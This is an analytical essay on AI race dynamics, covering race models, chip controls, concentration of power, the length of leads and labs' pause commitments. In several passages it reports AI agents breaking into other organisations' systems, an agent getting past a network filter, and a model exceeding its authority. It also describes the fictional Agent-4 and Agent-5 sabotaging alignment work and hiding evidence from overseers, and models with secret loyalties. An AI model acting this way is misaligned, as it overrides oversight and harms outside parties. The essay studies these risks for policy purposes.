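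Some people would rather have many AI systems that keep one another in check, as people do. Amodei doubts that this would work, because AI companies use broadly similar training and alignment techniques, so their systems may all fail in the same way. Most of those systems may also derive from a handful of base models. Where attacking is easier than defending, a few misaligned systems could do great damage even if most systems were good. These doubts are reasonable, but the risk of shared failures also weakens the case for concentration, because if every developer's methods share a flaw, even the few most careful companies will build something dangerous.

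### The entente strategy

None of this yet favours the West. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, supplied the best-known plan for keeping powerful AI under democratic control. The essay, from October 2024, is mostly about the good that AI could do, and the plan takes up a small part of it. Tegmark notes that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also calls the plan an "entente". It has five steps:

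1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain for advanced chips and scales up its AI quickly.
2. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
3. It uses the resulting advantage in AI to gain clear military superiority.
4. It offers a share of AI's benefits to other countries that support its aims, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.
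5. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they do better by giving up the competition and taking the same offer.

The coalition's technical advantage only has to last until the bargain is complete. The fourth step is essential because an adversary that faces only chip controls and a stronger military has a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Whether China would respond by bargaining or by racing harder is a separate dispute. Tegmark replies that nobody can win this way because nobody can control the technology.

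Amodei restated the strategy on 26 January 2026 in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei asks the reader to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" of 50 million, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking many times faster than people. He then asks what would happen if one country's military owned it and no other country had anything similar.

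Amodei thinks other countries probably could not defend themselves against the leader in AI. Nuclear weapons might not deter an attacker whose AI could find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Defences against drones, hacking and propaganda might work, but only for a country with comparable AI. And because each generation of AI helps build the next, the leader might keep pulling further ahead. Amodei concludes that an authoritarian country must not reach this self-reinforcing stage first. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.

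Amodei's first defence is to refuse to sell China chips, chip-making tools or datacentres, which he thinks may be the most important single measure. He thinks democracies should then use AI to protect themselves and contain autocracies, but only in ways that don't make them more like their adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He also wants close scrutiny of AI companies and an international taboo against the worst abuses.

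The 2026 version ties the coalition's lead to safety more explicitly. Amodei wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would continue. He proposed using chip controls to slow those countries by a few years, which democracies could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully while still winning comfortably. A common legal framework would restrain companies inside the democracies. Companies might not use the extra time for safety, however.

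The size of the buffer is uncertain too. Amodei says China is several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity. But a country that is years behind in making chips can be much closer in models, because it can train on chips it bought earlier or rents abroad.

Supporting chip controls also doesn't commit anyone to the rest of the strategy. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's essay, finds its calls to action too weak but agrees with him about export controls. People who want frontier development to stop and people who want the West to win can both support these controls, because both want fewer powerful chips in places that no agreement covers. Amodei has written elsewhere that such controls, together with transparency laws, "are not enough".

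### How a close race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which the paper assumes will be so powerful that each team badly wants to finish first.

Each team's capability at building AI is a random number between zero and some maximum. The team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

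Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to another team. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 minus the enmity if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't care who wins as long as the AI works, while those with an enmity of 1 consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by a lead *d* and chooses a safety level *s*, and *e* is the enmity. To win, the follower must choose a safety level below *s* − *d*, so the most it can expect from undercutting the leader is just under *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower then receives 1 − *e*. On average, accepting defeat is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting does not pay as long as

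*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *d*/*e*, its lead divided by enmity. If the lead is larger than the enmity, it chooses complete safety. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.4. The follower would then have to cut its own safety level to 0.2 to win, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win has the same expected payoff (0.4 × 0.5), so the follower has no reason to try.

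In this model, the leading team takes as many precautions as its lead and the level of enmity allow, and no team is careful by nature. That supports the racers' belief that a lead lets a lab take precautions, but it conflicts with their belief that it matters a great deal which lab leads.

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, and so does giving them more information. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2:

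| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Teams know nobody's capability, even their own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 33% | 67% |
| **Every team knows everyone's** | 42% | 67% |

A team's precautions affect the outcome only if that team wins. With five evenly matched teams, each team will probably lose, so each gives up little by cutting safety to improve its chances. When capabilities are public, having more teams also tends to narrow the gap between the top two, and the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

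Information about capabilities does harm in a similar way. In this example, two teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety, because a small cut in safety would improve their chances of winning too little to justify the added risk. Once they can see that the race is close, they have more reason to make the same cut, because it could decide who wins.

However, a larger field can be safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

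Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. An entente follows only part of this advice. It might unite the democracies and lengthen their lead, but it could increase enmity towards the countries it excludes. If the lead rose from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. The fourth step of Amodei's strategy, sharing the benefits, could prevent this if rivals believed the offer.

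The result about information seems to count against inspection, a supposed advantage of having few developers, but teams in the 2013 model have no way to make or keep an agreement. Later work on two firms gives a different result. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms advance their AI while the safe level of capability also rises, and going above that level risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. They can race at full speed or pace, which means the leader goes only so far beyond the safe level and then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in a model of this kind. A firm that can't see its rival's progress can't tell whether the rival is waiting. Whether information makes the race more or less dangerous therefore depends on whether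 firms can use it to hold back together or only to compete.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also shows that even a very concentrated industry can race. When the danger of disaster is low enough, racing at full speed is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone), and no equilibrium keeps two equally advanced firms pacing permanently. Under one set of assumptions, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

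*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a laboratory race who had fallen behind made more unsafe choices. The result is only suggestive because the race was short and stylised, the players risked only their own losses, and the researchers had not preregistered the exploratory analysis behind it. Still, it fits the 2013 model, in which the follower's temptation to undercut forces the leader to take risks.

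### How fragmentation turns safety money into speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. In this model, dividing the same total resources among more companies leads each company to devote a larger share to speed.

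To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the industry has 100 units of resources. Two companies with 50 units each might put 40% into speed, which leaves 60 units for safety. Ten companies with 10 units each might put 70% into speed, which leaves 30. With the same total resources, AGI would arrive sooner and with half as much safety work behind it.

The model also has a critical number of companies, below which a company can expect to gain from reaching AGI even after allowing for the risk of doom. Once there are more companies than that, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain how executives can sincerely warn that AI could be disastrous while spending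 billions on building it.

Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the same critical number. Below that number, extra resources lower the chance that AGI brings doom when it arrives, because companies can do more safety work while also moving faster; above it, they raise that chance. A tax on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe and a fragmented one safer. A government would need to know which side of that number today's industry is on before relying on this result, and that can't be determined from the model.

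According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and new capabilities. In the model, however, adding a government project that put safety ahead of speed could also help, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private companies to be more cautious.

### Fewer builders and faster building

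Reducing the number of developers and having the remaining ones go faster are separate proposals. Governments could merge companies, license only a few or restrict chips, and then require the remaining developers to go slowly. A careful lab could also speed up while all its competitors stay in the race. People who argue for racing usually recommend both proposals, but the models support only reducing the number of developers.

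In the 2013 model, a team can go faster only by taking fewer precautions, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, resources that a company spends on speed are unavailable for safety. A company in their model can even gain by convincingly committing to a slower, safer approach, which is nearly the opposite of racing, because its competitors should then slow down too.

Founding a new lab because the existing ones are careless also reduces concentration. With an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 2 and public information, the 2013 formulas give a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 53% with three. The new lab would have to offset that increase by lowering the risk in some other way.

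A defender of racing can fairly object that both models assume their conclusion about speed. In both, work on more capable AI teaches nobody how to align it, and the 2013 model includes no team that would take more care than its rivals in the same position. If such learning or such a team exists and matters enough, a careful lab's speed could do more good than harm, but the evidence for that has to come from outside these models.

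### Power in too few hands

The main objection to concentrating AI in a few labs is that it could let a few people seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to take over a state, including an established democracy. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, because soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the government running, and enough refusals can stop a plot. Plotters with AI that can do those jobs would not need to persuade anyone.

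Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, which pass every security test but act for their maker once the armed forces depend on them. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and use it to gather power until nobody can resist.

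Amodei shares much of this concern. He fears that there could be too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people able to operate an army of drones without needing anyone else to carry out their orders. He also worries about AI companies, though he admits this is awkward to say as the chief executive of one. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

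Defenders of concentration can reply that a few developers are easier to watch than many. Davidson and his co-authors want rules against using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and wider access to frontier systems for the people who are supposed to provide checks. Auditors could audit three companies more thoroughly than thirty. But Davidson and his co-authors also propose a limit on concentration. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that secret loyalties to one person can't spread through all those systems.

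The objection is harder to reconcile with the need for a lead. While the leading companies in Plan C used up their lead, only a small number of people would have access to the most powerful technology in the world. A longer lead would give them more time for alignment but also more opportunity to take power. Outside oversight would reduce this danger, but Plan C would need it in place before the pause begins.

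Someone who thinks extinction is likely may accept a greater risk of tyranny, believing that people can recover from it. But in his own essay, Amodei fears that an AI-enabled autocracy could be almost impossible to overthrow because it would no longer depend on human soldiers and police.

### One Western project or several

The case for concentration, taken to its limit, is a case for a single Western project, perhaps under the American government. With one developer there would be no race inside the West, and the government could give the project military-grade security.

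*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be worse than several. Hadshar and Davidson wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A single project would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the one with China. It could have better security, but it would also be a more attractive target for spies. The effect on power seemed clearer to them, since a single project would have no domestic rival to expose its abuses, match its capabilities or offer its customers and employees an alternative.

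Supporters of a single project can answer that public institutions could supply those checks. Congress, courts and inspectors already oversee some secret programmes, and a public project would answer to voters, unlike a private company. This is plausible if those institutions keep up with the technology and still have some power over the people running the project. It is much less plausible if the project gives the executive AI workers that can do the work without anyone who might object.

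The formal models can't settle this question. The 2013 model has only two outcomes, successful AI and disaster, so a successful AI that its owner uses to rule everyone else still counts as a success for the winner. Leaving out political power would naturally make having fewer developers look better than it would if the model included it. Amodei's version of the entente avoids the extreme of a single project by keeping several companies under one legal framework. Those companies still compete, so this gives up some of the safety benefits of a single project in exchange for some protection against its leaders.

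### Wide access, defence and accountability

Other critics, including Naam, want to spread AI capabilities far beyond a few companies. The most open method is to release a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Independent researchers can then examine the model itself instead of relying on its maker's account. Hospitals, small companies and poorer countries can build their own defences, and no company or government can cut them off from the model.

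Amodei's argument about military power gives this some support, perhaps more than he intends. If only a country with comparable AI can defend itself, every country outside the coalition depends on the coalition's good intentions. An ally with no frontier AI of its own would have little protection if the leading democracy turned hostile.

But wide access also helps attackers, and which side gains more depends on the field. In cybersecurity, Amodei thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up or even getting ahead. He is much less hopeful about biology. A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders must detect it, develop a treatment and get it to huge numbers of people very quickly. If one person in a million would use a model to start an epidemic, the other 999,999 may not be able to stop it, even with the same model.

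Openness is also hard to reverse. A company that runs its own model can add safeguards later or block a user who seems to be planning an attack. After it releases the weights, it can do neither, and other people can train the existing safeguards away. This matters more for a model that could help make a weapon than for a weak one, so a sensible policy on openness might change as models improve.

Some of the benefits don't require open weights. Many people can use a model that only one company builds, and outside experts can test it without owning a copy. Companies can also give defenders early access to a model that is good at finding security flaws. These arrangements protect the public only as long as the company chooses to keep them or the law requires it to. Critics of concentration have good reason to ask for rights of access that a company can't withdraw, even if they lose the argument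 about releasing weights.

### Western and responsible

Proponents of racing also have to explain why Western developers would be the responsible ones. Amodei does not take this for granted. He places democracies second on his list of threats, after the Chinese Communist Party, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that stop it from using its forces against its own people. He adds that some of those safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

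Anthropic's conduct has drawn criticism of this kind. The Decoder's account of the January essay mentions critics who accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition. Others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps American immigration authorities track migrants. The charge about competition is hard to test because the same rules can serve both a company's interests and the public's. Bueno de Mesquita, for example, told UChicago Harris that companies may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors.

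The dispute of February 2026 offers evidence for both sides. The Trump administration penalised Anthropic for refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its models, which a reliable guardian of democratic limits would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic could refuse publicly and stay in business, while a Chinese company that openly defied the Communist Party would probably have had a harder time. The dispute also shows a drawback of having several suppliers, since Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the military of AI once OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the same government.

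Defenders of the entente can accept these criticisms and still prefer Western control. Elections, courts and a free press sometimes fail, but they give citizens far more ways to expose abuse and remove the people responsible than citizens of an autocracy have. For someone whose main fear is a permanent dictatorship, that is a substantial reason to want democracies in front.

Western control is a much weaker reason to race for someone whose main fear is loss of control. If nobody knows how to align a system, democratic ownership won't make it more obedient. In the 2013 model, a Western lab with a narrow lead and a bitter rival would take the same risks as any other lab in that position. Western control would reduce the chance of an AI takeover only if Western labs were better at alignment or more willing to give up speed for it.

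## Can a lead be spent on safety, and would it be?

The racing argument relies on a lead to give the leading lab time for caution. As in Alexander's Plan C, the leader slows down when it reaches a dangerous level of capability and uses the months before its rivals arrive to work on alignment and protect its systems from theft. For premise 3 to hold, the lead must be long enough to be useful, and the people who hold it must be willing to give it up.

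### What the months are for

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, gave this idea its best-known form. He thinks people can't align a vastly superhuman AI directly, because the gap in intelligence is too wide. They could perhaps align a system somewhat more capable than themselves, then set millions of copies of it to work on aligning the next one. He wants extremely high confidence before each further tenfold increase in effective computing power.

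Most of Aschenbrenner's precautions would slow a developer down. It might have to move a large fraction of its computing power from improving its models to alignment research, and spend as much on monitoring its AI systems as on running them. He also wants datacentres cut off from outside networks, models that have learned no biology or chemistry, and the riskiest training methods delayed as long as possible. He admits that a true superintelligence could probably get around almost any security scheme, but the precautions would leave more margin for error.

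One of Aschenbrenner's examples is a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A country two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead after the delay, while a country two months ahead would be four months behind. He therefore wants a lead large enough for the leader to "cash in" part of it, and thinks two months would leave no margin for safety.

His argument is in tension with his view that a lead of mere months could be militarily decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast. A fast explosion is when caution is most necessary, but it is also when a government would give up the most by pausing, because each month is worth more. He dismisses a safety treaty as fanciful for much the same reason, since a country that secretly broke it could gain a huge edge. But a leader deciding whether to pause would face the same temptation.

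Holden Karnofsky (2022) argues in *Racing through a minefield* that a developer that pushes AI forward too fast could cause a catastrophe, while one that goes too slowly could let someone less cautious cause it. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, summarised his response in four parts: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI lab, and information security. The careful lab depends on the other three. Without standards it has no agreed point at which to stop, and without security theft could end its lead while it waits.

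Karnofsky was working at Anthropic by the time of a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, writes that Karnofsky rejects the common picture of AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would like to slow down but feels forced to race. Karnofsky thinks a company can get very large safety benefits for a very small "tax", and that its competitors will adopt measures that burden them so little. He also thinks Anthropic is successfully walking a "thin line" between racing to win and putting safety first, though he is judging his own employer.

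If safety takes so few resources, a careful lab hardly needs a lead, because it never has to stop for long. Aschenbrenner's plan needs one because he expects the important precautions to take months. Both views could be right about different precautions. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons require few resources, but nobody knows how long it would take to align a superintelligence.

### One lead, two endings

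The scenario *AI 2027* describes a leader that has to make this choice. In autumn 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and the safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging alignment work. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to an older model. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide.

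In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but not the problem. By November its lead has grown to three months, and China is frightened enough to offer unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the AI goes on to kill almost everyone in 2030.

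In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and trains a more transparent but weaker model, which speeds up AI research 20-fold, down from 70-fold with Agent-4. The lead is gone by December, and the first aligned model does not appear until January 2028, so the work takes longer than OpenBrain's two-month lead allowed.

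The president then uses emergency powers to make five trailing American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's supply rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. With the extra computing power, it is slowly pulling ahead again by February. Even in the ending where humanity survives, a two-month lead is too short for the alignment work, and the government has to create a second one.

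*AI 2027* illustrates how people could use a lead of almost any length as an argument against stopping, though a scenario can't show how a real committee would vote. In the scenario, a pause seems too dangerous when the lead is two months and unnecessary when it is three months and growing. *AI 2027* also states that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation, and Kokotajlo's team has since proposed its Plan A instead.

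### How long leads are now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the top place on this index changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Open models trailed the frontier by about four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

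A single company could expect to stay ahead for roughly seven weeks. If several leading companies stopped together, as in Alexander's Plan C, they would have to worry only about developers outside the group, and four months is probably a better estimate of that lead. Only the top of the institute's range would cover a six-month delay like Aschenbrenner's, with one month to spare.

The gap between countries looks small too. Euronews (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. But we can't convert a difference in scores into months of lead without knowing how quickly the scores are rising.

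All these figures are imperfect measures of a lead. They mostly compare released models, and any company may have a much better one in-house, so the real gap could be longer or shorter than the public one. Release dates also depend on marketing and on how much testing a company does, so a cautious company will look further behind than it is.

An average over many tests can also hide how good a model is at AI research, the ability that matters most here. A test score doesn't show how many copies of a model its owner can run, either. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips might match the leader's best model four months later and still get far less research out of it. In *AI 2027*, this difference in computing power helped OpenBrain more than its two-month lead did.

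### What shrinks a lead and what stretches it

A lead lasts only while its holder can keep others from copying its work. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought American labs were so badly protected that China could easily steal their algorithms. He wrote that the essential recipe for a frontier model could be explained in a one-hour call. Stealing the weights of an automated researcher would be worse, since the thief could start an intelligence explosion without training a model of its own. A thief that took fewer precautions might reach superintelligence first.

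A company may be unable to prevent the theft of its model weights on its own. Anthropic (2026) cited a RAND report on protecting model weights when it announced its current safety policy. RAND judged that security good enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Theft during a pause would be especially damaging because the thief would immediately catch up with a leader that was no longer advancing.

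Rivals can also catch up legally. Companies publish research, employees change jobs, and a new product shows competitors what is possible. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. A leader could slow imitation by publishing and releasing less, but it would lose revenue, and outsiders would have less chance to find its mistakes.

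Recursive self-improvement could have the opposite effect. In August 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, AI speeds up research 25-fold at OpenBrain and tenfold at DeepCent, which is two months behind. At DeepCent's speed, that gap equals 20 months of ordinary progress. If both companies continued at those speeds for another month, OpenBrain would make 25 months of ordinary progress and DeepCent ten, widening the gap to 35 months. DeepCent would need three and a half months to cover that, so OpenBrain's lead would have grown by six weeks.

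But if OpenBrain stops, DeepCent covers the original 20 months of progress in two months, or in one month if its own AI improves enough to double its speed. A leader that measures its lead before pausing may therefore have less time than it expects. Self-improvement extends a developer's lead while it keeps going but helps rivals catch up sooner if it stops, which makes stopping harder to choose.

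The leader can still gain from pausing if AI also speeds up alignment research. At 20 times the normal pace, a two-month pause would allow more than three years' worth of work. This is the hope behind both Plan C and Aschenbrenner's plan, and it depends on whether the leader can trust the AI doing the research.

### Promises made in advance

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead makes the leader more careful. Real companies can use a lead for other purposes, such as launching products and raising money. Their promises and actions so far are the best evidence of what they would do.

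In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team broke up in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, from unnamed sources, that the team's share of computing power had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. It was never entirely clear how OpenAI would count the 20%. Still, the promise was a small version of what Aschenbrenner wants a leader to do, and OpenAI made it while holding an unusually comfortable lead, since GPT-4 remained the leading model for most of a year. Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, wrote in June 2024 that no lab had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety.

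Anthropic made a more formal promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safety procedures.

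Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the risk to the world depends on every developer and not just one. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company admits that this situation had not yet arisen, but says it was likely enough to prepare for.

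Anthropic also gave practical reasons in its announcement. The policy's capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Government action on safety had been slow, and Anthropic thought it might be impossible to meet the strictest requirements without help from others. The company could have made the later safeguards easy to satisfy, but decided this would undermine the policy's intent. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

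These are reasonable concerns, and abandoning a promise openly is better than quietly weakening it. But Anthropic's main reason is essentially the racing argument. If that argument justifies removing a commitment to stop, it may also justify not stopping when the time comes.

Anthropic's remaining commitment is narrower and depends on having a lead, which makes it a company policy version of premise 3. If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

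These conditions would seldom hold if leads are as short as Epoch's figures suggest. If a different company takes the lead about every seven weeks, the leader will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

The capability condition, however, may be close to being met. For now, a highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year. Anthropic clarified in April that this refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researcher productivity. METR's November estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is below this threshold by much less than the estimate's margin of error. Anthropic could soon have a model that the commitment covers without having the lead required for the commitment to take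 effect.

The policy includes another commitment for a closer race. If all the competitors at this level can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay its own models until it does. This could keep Anthropic from becoming the least cautious of several careful companies. The commitment would not apply if even one of those competitors were careless, which is the situation the racing argument is about.

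The April update also makes clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but so is any company. A promise to pause is useful because it still applies when pausing would hurt the company.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies have since paused some of their work without such a promise requiring it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra*.

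At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. On 31 August it reported, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, where models learn by trial and error.

A second round of restraint came in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. A few days later Reuters,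 citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Both companies paused work in August because their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The pauses show that these companies will interrupt valuable work after a serious accident, which is to their credit. But premise 3 requires a leader to stop before an accident, because it may be unable to correct the mistake after losing control of a superintelligence.

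September's pause is harder to classify. Nobody has reported that the agent's conversation with the chatbot did any damage, yet OpenAI stopped a lot of work. Treating a small breach as a warning of larger ones is roughly what a careful leader should do. But OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and it might have reacted less strongly to the same breach a year earlier.

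Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of restraint before harm, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own test results. The decision was probably also in the company's commercial interest, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority. Aschenbrenner, in *Want to win the AGI race?*, had argued that the ability to align AGI could be the binding constraint on deploying it, which would make solving alignment worth a lot of money. This incentive works for faults that testers can see, but a model that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards would still look like a good product.

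A company can also keep using a model internally after withholding it from the public. If loss of control begins with AI systems that are doing a lab's own research, cancelling the launch leaves much of the danger in place. The training pauses are better evidence on this point because they interrupted work inside the company. But when OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, most of the computing power this freed went to other models.

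The pauses whose length is known were also short. Anthropic later delayed its next model by six weeks or more, but even that is close to the seven weeks a company typically spends at the top of Epoch's index. The public record doesn't show whether these companies stopped for as long as they could without falling clearly behind or for as long as their repairs took.

But the pauses weaken the claim that a company in a close race can't slow down. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some work without a binding agreement or a long lead. If a company can pause for weeks without first getting far ahead, it has less reason to race for a lead. A year-long pause would be a much harder test, and no frontier company has tried one.

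### Knowing when to stop

A developer that plans to stop at a dangerous level of capability has to recognise that level when it gets there. Anthropic's efforts to assess its models for biological weapons risk show how difficult this can be. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, and its results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

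In that case Anthropic took the cautious option, and the stronger safeguards were a reasonable burden. Ambiguous evidence would be much harder to act on if caution meant giving up a six-month lead. Aschenbrenner expects moments when the measurements look acceptable, there are a few signs of danger, and the people in charge mostly don't know what is going on. He thinks they should eventually take building the next generation of superintelligence as seriously as launching a military operation.

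The AI might also interfere with the evidence. Anthropic anticipates in its policy that very capable systems could do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and that assessors would have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the research. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 knows what evidence would persuade the committee to stop and makes sure it never appears. In that case, a plan to stop when the warning signs become clear would fail even if everyone kept their promises.

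Someone also needs the authority to stop. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission. The board and the trust must explicitly approve going ahead if the case for it depends heavily on the risks that competitors' systems already pose. This check is sensible because it applies when the company is relying on something like the racing argument.

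Outside experts have a smaller role, which is to review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information. In those cases the review is required. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, which is more than half of the seven weeks that a lead on Epoch's index typically lasts. Since April the trust has been able to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Employees and the public can read the reviewers' criticism of a decision, but the reviewers can't overrule it.

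The people making these decisions may also have a lot to lose by stopping. In *AI 2027*, the company leaders and defence officials who decide whether to slow down would lose much of their power by doing so. A real chief executive also has to consider investors, customers and staff. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the AI build-out as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to it. Under that pressure, even a careful company could interpret an ambiguous test result in its own favour.

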